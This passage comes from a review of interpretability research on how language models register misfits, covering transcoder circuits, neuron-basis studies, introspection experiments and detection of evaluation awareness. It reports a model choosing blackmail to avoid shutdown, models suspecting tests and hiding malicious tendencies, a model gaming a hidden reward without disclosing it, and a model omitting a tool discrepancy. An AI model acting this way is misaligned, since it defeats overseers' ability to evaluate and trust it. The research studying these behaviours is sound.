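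The feature may be less specific to errors than these tests suggest. Some of the passages that activate it most strongly contain names such as "thisFunctionCrashes" and "notAValidPythonModule", so it may also respond to words about failure. Templeton and colleagues don't claim that it covers every kind of error, and they suspect that many other features represent errors too.

They then clamped the feature, which means holding its activity at a chosen value while the model runs:

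- With correct code and a high value, the model predicted an error message for a bug that wasn't there.
- With buggy code and a strongly negative value, it predicted the result the code would have given without the bug.
- With an extra ">>>" at the end of the prompt, which marks the start of a new line of code, the same kind of negative clamping made the model write the program again without the bug.

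In the second and third cases, the researchers pushed the feature in the same direction, and the ending of the prompt determined whether the model produced a result or a corrected program. They describe the rewriting as delicate, because it depends on the details of the prompt.

The negative values are a weakness. An autoencoder feature is always zero or positive, so a strongly negative value puts the model in a state that the feature never produces on its own. Setting the feature to zero would be a cleaner test of what happens when the error signal is missing. The experiments also show only the outputs, not the steps between the feature and the output.

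### The same connection can have different results

To follow those steps, researchers need to know how strongly one feature drives another, which is easy to calculate for transcoder features. Besides the vector *d* that it adds when active, each feature has a vector *e* with which it reads the residual stream. If feature *i* has an activity of *a*ᵢ, it changes the input of a later feature *j* by

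*a*ᵢ(*d*ᵢ · *e*ⱼ) = *a*ᵢ*V*ᵢⱼ, where *V*ᵢⱼ = *d*ᵢ · *e*ⱼ

*V*ᵢⱼ is the virtual weight from *i* to *j*, called "virtual" because the model doesn't store it. In the cross-layer transcoders that Ameisen and colleagues used, a feature can add a different vector at each later layer, so *d*ᵢ is the sum of the vectors that *i* adds before *j* reads the stream.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a feature for claims that don't fit adds *d* = (2, 1). A later feature for answering No reads with *e* = (1, 0), and another for correcting a mistake reads with *e* = (0, 1). The virtual weights are 2 and 1, so if the first feature has an activity of 4, it contributes 8 to "answering No" and 4 to "correcting a mistake".

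A transcoder feature becomes active only if its total input exceeds a threshold. Let the threshold be 10 for both of the later features, and let the instruction in the prompt contribute some input of its own:

| Task | Later feature | From the misfit feature | From the instruction | Total | Active? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no question | Answering No | 8 | 5 | 13 | Yes |
| Yes-or-no question | Correcting a mistake | 4 | 0 | 4 | No |
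| Proofreading | Answering No | 8 | 0 | 8 | No |
| Proofreading | Correcting a mistake | 4 | 8 | 12 | Yes |

The misfit feature has the same activity and the same virtual weights in both tasks, but it leads to "No" in one and a correction in the other. The extra ">>>" in Claude 3 Sonnet may have worked similarly.

### Which connections matter in real text

A list of a feature's largest virtual weights can be misleading. Millions of features share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so two features can have a large virtual weight between them even if they are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. They listed the strongest connections of a feature that promotes names of games, and many of the connected features had no clear relation to games.

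Their remedy is to take into account how often two features are active together. The measure is called target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA:

TWERAᵢⱼ = (E[*a*ᵢ*a*ⱼ] / E[*a*ⱼ]) × *V*ᵢⱼ

E stands for the average over many tokens of text. The fraction is the source feature's average activity, with each token weighted by how active the target feature is on it.

To continue the example, suppose that the text has only five tokens, on which the misfit feature has activities of 4, 2, 0, 0 and 0. For "answering No", with activities of 3, 1, 0, 1 and 0, the fraction is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1) / (3 + 1 + 1) = 2.8. Multiplying by the virtual weight of 2 gives a TWERA of 5.6. With two more targets added:

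| Later feature | Reads with | Virtual weight | Activity on the five tokens | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering No | (1, 0) | 2 | 3, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 5.6 |
| Correcting a mistake | (0, 1) | 1 | 0, 2, 0, 0, 2 | 1 |
| Names of ships | (2, 1) | 5 | 0, 0, 0, 5, 0 | 0 |
| Answering Yes | (−1, −1) | −3 | 0, 0, 2, 2, 1 | 0 |

"Names of ships" has the largest virtual weight, but TWERA removes it because it is never active at the same time as the misfit feature. The misfit feature suppresses "answering Yes" (last row), which may be why that feature is silent on the first two tokens, yet TWERA also removes this connection. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the measure handles inhibition badly. They also found that some connections with tiny virtual weights ranked highly just because the two features often occur together.

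TWERA is also limited to direct connections at a single token position. In the banana question, the colour word comes before the point where the model answers, so at least one step on the way to "Yes" or "No" has to pass through attention, and TWERA would not include that step.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, confirmed that interference occurs in a trained model, a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. When the model predicts the final "E" of "ACETYLCHOLINE", the preceding token is "IN", and the largest direct virtual weight from "IN" promotes "utions". Because "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text, this connection can only make predictions worse. It does little damage because other connections outweigh it.

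In that model, removing the 70% of connections with the least effect on the output increased the loss, which measures prediction error, by only about 0.01 nats. But the expanded description has about 331 million connections, and the researchers estimate that tens of percent of them are helpful. Even with the interference gone, understanding the whole model from its connections would mean interpreting tens of millions of them. Looking up the main connections of a few chosen features is more realistic.

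### Two features for green

In work they present as preliminary, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, studied features that look alike but have different effects. When they asked a model for the colour of grass in one word, two features in similar middle layers, A and B, were active on the same token. Both were also active on passages of code about green, and both directly promoted words for green. Suppressing Feature B changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing Feature A did not change it.

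Features A and B differ in which downstream features rank highest by TWERA. Feature A connects to features for hex codes, which programmers use to write colours as numbers. Feature B connects to features for naming colours in various languages and in code, including one that promotes the word "green".

If that reading is right, Feature A should matter when the answer is a hex code. When the researchers asked the model for the hex value of green and suppressed Feature A, the answer changed from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue). This is better evidence than the original contrast because they had used the downstream features to predict where Feature A would have an effect.

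They then tried to measure how much the downstream features help. They assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, in each of which suppressing only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt. One group concerned the colour of a sapphire and contained a general colour feature, a feature for red, green and blue as a set, and a feature for naming blue. Only the last one mattered. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates in each group from most to least likely to be the effective one, and the researchers scored the position of the right feature:

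normalised rank = (position − 1) / (number of candidates − 1)

A perfect ranking scores 0, and random guessing averages 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Activating examples | 0.457 |
| Activating examples and directly promoted words | 0.446 |
| Activating examples and downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With activating examples alone, the right feature ranked 2.4 on average among four candidates, hardly better than the 2.5 expected by chance. With all the information, it ranked about 2.1, which is still poor. The researchers averaged over different orders of the candidates, but they tested only ten groups and report no margin of error, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. They also chose groups in which the standard descriptions looked similar, so those descriptions might do better on an ordinary selection of features.

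### What the same test could show about plausibility

The test did not use plausibility features, but its grass question resembles the banana question, and a variant asking whether grass is purple would involve such features. Researchers could collect features that are active at the word "purple" and have similar activating examples, such as false statements, mistakes, surprises and odd properties. They could then list the features downstream of each one, predict which tasks it affects, and suppress it in those tasks.

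The choice of tasks would matter more than the number of features. A feature that connects mainly to "say No" features should affect the model's answer to "Is grass purple?" but not its response when asked to correct the sentence "Grass is purple." Such a feature would be closer to a prepared answer than to a judgement about the claim. Asking "Is it wrong to say that grass is purple?" would help distinguish an answer from a judgement, because "Yes" would then reject the claim. If suppressing a feature made the model accept the claim under both wordings and leave the sentence uncorrected, that would be good evidence that the feature represents the mismatch between grass and purple.

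Judging whether arguments are valid would be another useful task to study. The evidence that plausibility affects these judgements comes mostly from whole directions for plausibility and validity, which align and can steer both kinds of judgement. If a plausibility feature activated the same downstream features in both, that would suggest a more specific route for the influence. If those shared features represented agreement, that would support the idea that the two directions overlap because both contain a general "yes".

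Goel and colleagues strengthened features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5 during a test in which the model could avoid a shutdown by blackmailing someone. Only one feature made the model choose blackmail, and it was the only one whose downstream features suggested acting on desperation instead of discussing it. Features for falsehood could differ in the same way. For example, a feature that is active in articles by fact-checkers may help the model write about false claims without making it reject any.

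### Steps that exist only in the dictionary

All of this assumes that the transcoder works the same way as the model it imitates. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) showed how that assumption can fail. A sparse autoencoder describes what the activations contain, but a transcoder also describes how a layer computes its output, and it can produce the same output through a different computation.

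Olah's example is a layer that computes the absolute value of every number in a list. It does so with two simple units per number:

|*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A transcoder trained on random lists of numbers learned the ReLU units correctly. Olah then made one list, (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), 5% of the training data. The transcoder developed an extra feature that detected this list and reproduced all of it, although the layer itself applies the same operation to every list. Training penalises active features, and one active feature incurs a smaller penalty than three.

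This could mislead someone who uses the transcoder to find causes. Suppose the extra feature has an activity of ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ − 2) and adds its activity times (1, 1, 1) to the output. For the repeated list, its activity is 1 and its output is correct. If *x*₃ falls to 0.5, the feature's activity also falls to 0.5, so by itself it gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), while the real layer gives (1, 1, 0.5). The transcoder therefore wrongly shows the third number affecting the first two outputs.

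Some falsehoods appear repeatedly in training text, so a transcoder might develop a single feature for "the Earth is flat" that directly causes the claim to be rejected, even if the model compares "flat" with "Earth" much as it compares "red" with "banana". Olah proposes penalising the transcoder when small changes to the input affect its output differently from the output of the layer it approximates. This removed the extra feature in the toy model. Olah doesn't expect a perfect match to be desirable in real models, where many features share the same neurons.

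Training further encourages transcoders to skip intermediate steps when they write to several layers at once. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) used a small logical model with a known mechanism and found that these transcoders can replace a chain of steps with a sum of single steps. In a real model, a path from a misfit to "false statement" to "No" could look like a direct link from the misfit to "No", and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model never represents the statement as false.

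Ameisen and colleagues tested how well their graphs matched the underlying model. They compared the graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another with the effect of removing the first feature, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. They also made the same changes in the transcoder version of the model and the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers, so connections that span fewer layers are more reliable.

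This doubt applies mainly to the named steps from "discordant statements" to "No" in the banana account. The finding that different features are active for yellow and red is about what the activations contain, and the evidence from the heads' weights doesn't depend on a dictionary.

### Labels and steering strength

Even a feature that matches the model's own computation can have a bad label. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to reproduce the main results of Templeton and colleagues with public autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B. They found features and steered with them, but the results depended heavily on the layer, the steering strength and the context. They also had trouble distinguishing features with similar themes. They point out that automatic labels don't reflect how a feature affects the output, so a label such as "implausible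 claims" is only a guess about what activates the feature.

Steering results can fail to generalise too. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer towards one task but, when added together, steer towards an unrelated one. Typical features may not behave like these specially trained vectors, but the results show that a direction need not have the same effect at every strength. A plausibility vector that reverses a model's answers at a high strength may therefore do something different at the strength it normally has in the model.

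### Reading single neurons instead

Some researchers prefer to study MLP neurons rather than dictionary features, because neurons are known to be part of the model. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe a neuron as a steering vector activated by context, because it adds a fixed vector, scaled by the neuron's activity, to the residual stream.

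The traditional objection to studying single neurons is that they respond to too many unrelated things. Templeton and colleagues compared features in Claude 3 Sonnet with neurons in earlier layers and found that for 82% of the features they sampled, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3. They also had Claude 3 Opus judge random features and random neurons by the text that activated them, and the features were significantly easier to interpret.

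One argument for studying neurons is that the text that activates them is the wrong place to look for what they do. The first part of Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability* (2026), a project of the Anthropic Fellows Program, gives the example of a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active for two seemingly unrelated inputs, a password-cracking tool and the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron adds "John" in both cases, as the tool is called John the Ripper. An automatic description based on the neuron's activating text doesn't mention John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

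This is the reverse of the case of the two green features, which had similar inputs but different effects. In both cases, examining the effects answered a question that examining the inputs had not.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata (2026) of Goodfire, an interpretability company, counts a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of these halves had one main job, and about another 7% had two related ones. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and the figures depend on what counts as one job and how much weak activity is included.

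A more detailed study from the same company, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), groups a neuron's activity by what drives it and what it drives, instead of by topic. The study used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. Most neurons had one role or one that mattered far more than the others. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activity in the experts raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Another model, given a written description of a neuron, could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

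For a plausibility neuron, the test behind the last figure is easier than it sounds. Random text would rarely contain a question about the colour of a banana, so a description such as "questions about fruit" might pass even though it doesn't mention plausibility. A harder test would be to distinguish "yellow" from "red" as answers to the same question.

The figure for sparsity may not carry over to other models either. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons per token each of 23 open models must keep to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number kept rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Larger models may therefore have more neurons to search through, even if each one is easy to interpret.

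In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons describe the model as sparsely as autoencoder features do, and that a circuit of only about 100 neurons controls whether a verb agrees with its subject. Grammatical agreement is a much simpler kind of consistency than the plausibility of a claim like "bananas are red", but the method could be applied to both.

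Researchers can use neurons to check whether a dictionary feature for plausibility combines separate properties. The penalty on activity favours using one feature for properties that usually occur together, so "plausible properties of things" might combine "the colour suits the fruit" with "the answer will be Yes". Researchers could find the neurons whose output differs most between the yellow and red sentences, then switch them off in questions about other objects, in sums and in requests for a correction. If the same small group mattered in every case, the model would have a general signal of fit in its neurons, but if each task depended on different neurons, the dictionary label would be too broad.

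Describing only the neurons would still leave out part of the banana judgement, because attention heads compare the colour with the fruit. Attention heads also mattered more than neurons in the model trained on number puzzles.

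## What models do when something does not fit: disowning words and suspecting a test

Researchers have produced some effects of a misfit by creating the internal signal themselves, for example by clamping a feature for code errors in Claude 3 Sonnet or steering Gemma 2 towards unsupported statements. Models also react to misfits in the text. If someone puts an out-of-place word into a model's reply and asks about it, the model usually says the word was an accident. If the details of a scenario seem too convenient, the model may treat the scenario as a test. Both reactions are easy to observe, but showing that an internal signal of inconsistency causes them is harder.

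### A word the model did not choose

Some models let users write the beginning of a reply for the model to continue, which is called prefilling. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used prefilling to study how Claude models tell their own words from someone else's. Lindsey gave the model a sentence such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall" and asked what word the sentence brought to mind. Lindsey then prefilled the reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and asked the model whether it had meant to say that or had said it by accident. The models typically disowned the word.

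A model could reach this answer by rereading the sentence and judging again whether "bread" is a likely response. Or it could compare "bread" with the prediction of what comes next that its activations already contained before the reply. Lindsey tried to find out which it does by changing those earlier activations while leaving the text alone.

This required a vector for each concept. If *h*(bread) is the residual stream just before the model replies to "Tell me about bread", then

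*v*(bread) = *h*(bread) − (average of *h* over 100 other words)

Lindsey added this vector to one layer of the residual stream over the sentence's tokens, at strengths from 1 to 16, and repeated the experiment with 50 random sentence-word pairs. Lindsey used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether each answer disowned the word.

Planting the matching concept made the models disown the word less often. The drop was largest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, and smaller in many of the others. In the "bread" example, Opus 4.1 first called the word intentional and made up a reason for it, then backed away from that explanation because it was so strange.

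Planting the concept after the inserted word, in the question about whether the word was an accident, had no similar effect. So "bread" has to be in the activations before the reply. Lindsey also planted unrelated concepts, and measured the drop in denials against whichever baseline had fewer denials, an unrelated concept or no concept. If planting a vector simply made the model more agreeable, an unrelated concept should have worked just as well.

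### What the model compares the word with

This is fairly strong evidence that the denial depends on comparing the inserted word with the model's earlier activity. It is weaker evidence that the model looks up what it had intended to say. The planted vector stays in the activations for the sentence, and the model can read those again when it answers the later question. It would therefore also find "bread" if it worked out what the sentence suggests only when asked.

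Lindsey accepts that the two strategies lie on a spectrum, because a model can attend to anything from the raw text to a late-layer prediction. Planting worked best at a layer slightly over halfway through Opus 4.1, which suggests the comparison uses something more processed than the words themselves.

The blogger kindgracekind proposes speaker detection as another way for a model to spot inserted words. A model gets plenty of practice at working out who wrote what, and could apply this to its own replies. kindgracekind finds the planting experiment "intriguing, but ultimately unsatisfying" as a way of telling speaker detection from the use of internal representations. It does seem poorly suited to that, because if the sentence's activations suggest "bread", then "bread" also looks more like an answer the assistant would give, so speaker detection predicts fewer denials too.

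Lindsey suggests that the mechanism may be concordance heads, like those that compare "yellow" with "banana". The query would represent the word in the reply, and the key would represent what the model had been about to say. This is speculation, since nobody traced the heads in this experiment. Lindsey changed one of the two things that the model compares, but did not find or change the result of the comparison. A more direct test would be to look for heads that attend from "bread" to the sentence only when the concept is planted, and then steer only their queries, as Kamath and colleagues did for the colour of bananas. If the same heads turned up in both experiments, disowning a word and rejecting a false claim would share a mechanism.

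### A year of follow-up experiments

Much of the later work concerns a companion experiment in which the model has to detect the planted concept. Researchers tell the model in the prompt that they will plant a "thought" on half of the trials, and ask whether it detects one. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept on about 20% of trials. When nothing was planted, the released models raised no false alarms in 100 trials.

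According to Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026), philosophers and psychologists still disagree about what introspection is, even in people. For the study of inconsistency, the relevant question is whether a model can detect activity that doesn't fit the context. A planted concept has nothing to do with the surrounding conversation, so a model that notices it may have some way of doing this.

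A simpler explanation is that adding a vector distorts the output and makes "yes" more likely whatever the question. Lindsey tested this by adding the same concept vectors while asking 20 questions whose answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and saw no increase in "yes" answers. *Introspection or entropy?* applies a similar check to open models, comparing the shift towards "yes" on the introspection question with the shift on unrelated factual questions. It concludes that current open models fail two conditions that genuine introspection would have to meet.

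*Latent Introspection* (Kulveit, 2026) reports a more favourable result for a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. In its replies, the model denied that anyone had planted a concept. But the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to its intermediate layers, showed clear signs of detection that faded in the last few layers. Giving the model accurate information about how introspection might work raised its detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%.

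The model could also partly identify which of nine concepts Kulveit had planted. Its answers carried 1.05 bits of information about the right concept, up from 0.61. If the nine concepts were equally common, perfect identification would give log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits, so the model often got the concept wrong. Still, random noise in the activations would not have produced this result.

In the December 2026 review *LLM Introspection*, Shiller repeated existing experiments on a wide range of models and called the results "fairly messy". Other factors can explain much of what looks like introspection, and Shiller thinks they generally undermine the case for it. One complication is that models may deny having mental states because of how they describe themselves as AIs, whatever their activations contain. Shiller considers the question open. The most plausible candidates for introspection are models that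 outsiders cannot examine directly, so Shiller argues that researchers at the leading companies now have to show that their models are different.

A finding from Anthropic shows how a model could name a "thought" without detecting anything. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), researchers made Claude Sonnet 4.5 begin by claiming that it had detected a planted thought. Its most likely next word was "elephant", which was already prominent in its activations while it was reading the question, although nobody had planted it. When the researchers planted another concept in those activations, the model named that concept in most trials. The model does seem to read its own earlier activations, but some of what it reads comes from ordinary associations with the prompt.

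These criticisms apply less to the inserted-word experiment because it included a comparison with unrelated concepts. If planting a concept only gave the model a general push towards "yes", the model would accept "bread" after any planted concept. However, Lindsey used only one prompt format and tested only Claude models. The workspace study also found something closer to an internal objection, as the word "BUT" appeared among the model's internal representations when researchers prefilled a reply that went against its preferences. Researchers could next remove that representation and see whether the model still disowns the reply.

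### Suspecting that a scenario is a test

In one of Anthropic's safety tests, a model in a simulated company learns that an engineer named Kyle is going to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Each fact is possible, but it is suspicious that together they give the model both a motive and the means for blackmail.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 decided against blackmail, and its written reasoning contained no hint that it suspected a test. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, looked for suspicion in its activations instead. A natural language autoencoder consists of two copies of the model under study, which the researchers train together. One turns an activation vector *h* into a short text, and the other turns the text back into a vector *ĥ*. Training reduces the error

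average of |*h* − *ĥ*|²

so the text has to carry as much information about the activation as possible. The finished autoencoders recovered 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations. For the blackmail scenario, one of the texts read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

Such texts are unreliable if taken literally. Training rewards accurate reconstruction whether or not the text is true, and the texts often contain false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one text named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. The researchers found broad themes more reliable than details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

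To measure suspicion on a larger scale, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and produced a text for each token. They counted a response as suspicious if a separate model judged that at least one of its 50 texts referred to a test. That model agreed with the researchers' own judgements on 97% of 186 texts.

They applied this method to 16 evaluations and to 50 real sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. On 10 of the evaluations, it flagged more than 5% of responses, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in writing. It flagged two of the real sessions, and in both the user was designing an evaluation. Live in the Future, a news site, reports Anthropic's figures as 26% for problems from a coding benchmark, 16% for tests of destructive coding and less than 1% for real conversations with Claude.

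The rule for counting makes these percentages hard to interpret. If a fraction *q* of all the texts mention a test, and the mentions are spread evenly, the share of flagged responses is

1 − (1 − *q*)⁵⁰

By this formula, 26% of responses would be flagged if only about 0.6% of the texts mentioned a test. If the judge wrongly flagged one text in a thousand, about 5% of responses would be flagged by mistake. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the measure to compare conditions, and warn that a score of 20% does not mean that the model thinks it is in a test 20% of the time.

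The method can also miss suspicion. In the blackmail evaluation, it detected suspicion less often than Opus 4.6 wrote that it suspected a test. This is partly because the method sampled only 50 tokens from a response several thousand tokens long. But even the texts for tokens right next to the written suspicion did not mention it.

### Is it implausibility that makes the model suspicious?

The part of the autoencoder that writes the texts is itself a language model, so it could be adding its own guess that a story about blackmail and an AI must be a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think this is less likely than if they had asked the model a follow-up question, because that part receives only one activation vector at a time. Real conversations that Anthropic had flagged as harmful or as attempts to get round the model's safeguards also had low rates of texts that mention a test, which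 suggests that an alarming topic alone doesn't produce them.

The researchers also steered Opus 4.6 using the difference between its activations on a prompt that said it was being tested and on a similar prompt that didn't. Steering towards "testing" raised the measured suspicion in all six evaluations they tried. This confirms that the method detects such information when it is present, but not that the model would have produced it without steering.

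Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic. For example, it turned an exam question about identifying a chemical into a message from someone who had just measured a sample in the lab. Measured suspicion of being tested was lower or unchanged in all 11 evaluations, though several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

That example shows why the link to implausibility is uncertain. A chemistry question with four options isn't implausible, but it looks like an exam, and some of the autoencoder's texts named the benchmark it came from. So a model can suspect a test because it recognises the format, without registering any conflict. The text about a "constructed scenario" fits better with the model inferring a test from implausible details, but the rewriting changed both format and plausibility. Separating their effects would require prompts in the same format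 that differ only in how believable one detail is.

A conflict within the prompt may also lead a model to suspect a test. Opus 4.6 normally gives an odd number when a user asks for one. When its instructions also revealed that even numbers would earn a reward, it nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The autoencoder's texts referred to the reward and to a possible alignment evaluation. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the texts, converted them back into vectors and used the difference to steer the model, which made odd answers much more common. So the representation of the reward influenced the answer. They did not run the same experiment on the suspicion of an evaluation, so it may not have affected the answer.

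*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* provides evidence that suspicion affects behaviour. During some alignment evaluations, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared among the internal representations of Claude models. When the researchers removed these representations, the models sometimes showed malicious tendencies that were otherwise hidden, so the representations affect what the models do in a test. But the evidence that implausible details produce these representations comes mostly from the content of a few transcripts.

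### Registering a conflict without mentioning it

Unspoken suspicion is one example of a model registering something it does not report. In another, researchers told Opus 4.6 to use a program to work out a simple sum whose answer is 491, but rigged the program to return 492. The model answered 491 and did not mention the program's different result.

An attribution graph suggests how this happened. Features for numbers ending in 91 were already active when the model read the sum, and they outweighed a feature for 92 at the program's output. The natural language autoencoder's text referred to incorrectness and deception when the model gave its answer, but not at earlier tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the model registered the discrepancy but did not plan to deceive anyone. The instructions asked for accurate reports but also described the program's output as hidden from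 the user for security reasons, which may have discouraged the model from mentioning it.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives a more general account, which distinguishes the representations a model can put into words from the rest. To find them, the researchers measured how a small change in the residual stream at one layer affects the final layer, at the same token and all later ones, and averaged this effect over a thousand prompts. The average, a matrix *J*, shows which words an activation makes the model more likely to say at some point, across many contexts. They call this the Jacobian lens.

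An example with invented numbers shows what the lens can leave out. Suppose an activation is (3, 11), and increasing the first number by 1 raises the score of the word "wrong" by 2 on average, while the second number has no consistent effect on any word. The lens gives "wrong" a score of 2 × 3 = 6. The first number accounts for only 3² / (3² + 11²) ≈ 7% of the vector's squared length, but it is the part the model can report. The lens leaves out the second number, which could still affect the next word in a particular context.

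The real proportions are similar. When the researchers divided the vectors for various concepts into a reportable part and a remainder, the reportable part typically made up 6 to 7% of the variance. They then asked the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and name it, and they swapped that item for another in the model's activations. Swapping the reportable parts put the new item among the model's five most likely answers on 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainders at the same strength. The effect of swapping the remainders disappeared when the researchers prevented the concept from re-entering the reportable part in later layers.

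A model can also use a property without being able to report it at that moment, and asking about the property can make it reportable. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in which the next word had to be an adjective. When they asked it to continue the passage, it chose an adjective, but the lens never showed the word "adjective". When they asked which part of speech would come next, the lens showed "adjective" at three points in the same passage.

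The same could be true of a misfit. A model might give "red" a low probability after "banana" without a word such as "wrong" becoming reportable, unless someone asks whether the sentence is right. The lens does show a bug in code that a model has been asked to read, and the model flagging suspicious search results as an attempt to give it hidden instructions. The study didn't measure how often conflicts stay outside the reportable part. The lens also covers only single-token words, so it could miss a concept that takes several tokens.

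According to Anthropic's summary of the work, Claude could still talk fluently, use correct grammar and recall simple facts when researchers blocked its reportable representations, but it lost the ability to do more complex reasoning. A model therefore seems able to read ordinary text without being able to report what it registers.

### Inconsistencies that models miss

This gap matters when people use models to check documents. *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents* (Lovering, Ebner and colleagues, 2026) introduces FIND, a benchmark for this task. Financial experts inserted one inconsistency into each of 375 test documents, mostly financial reports and economic analyses, with a median length of 35,000 tokens. Creating and checking each inconsistency took about two hours. A model has to list every inconsistency it can find, quote the conflicting passages and explain what is wrong.

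In one document, the text gives a town's available cash as $32,813,163, while a table gives $38,813,163. To notice this, a model has to compare two numbers in different places. In another document, a table of school enrolment gives a total of 5,155, but its rows add up to 5,208. Here a model has to add the rows before it can check the total, and in the small models that Bertolazzi and colleagues studied, the addition came too late.

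GPT-5, the best model in the study, found 64% of the inserted inconsistencies. According to the paper's abstract, the best models miss almost half, which is hard to reconcile with GPT-5 missing 36%. Performance fell as documents got longer. GPT-5 also found mistakes that nobody had planted. It listed 196 possible inconsistencies in 50 research papers, and the researchers judged 136 of them genuine. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so newer models may do better.

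The benchmark alone doesn't show why the model missed inconsistencies. The model may never have compared the two passages, in which case no signal of the conflict existed. Or it may have registered the conflict but failed to list it, as when Opus 4.6 left out the discrepancy between 491 and 492. The prompt explicitly asked for inconsistencies, but that doesn't rule out the second possibility. In the Qwen model that Kulveit studied, a detection signal faded before the output even though the question was direct.

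FIND's design would let researchers tell these cases apart in an open model. Each altered document has an original without the planted conflict, and the experts marked the first point at which a reader could notice the conflict. Researchers could run a model on both versions and compare its activations from that point on. If a probe trained on other documents could tell the versions apart even where the model missed the conflict, the model's activations would have carried some information about it. Researchers would then have to strengthen that signal and see whether the model listed the inconsistency it had missed.
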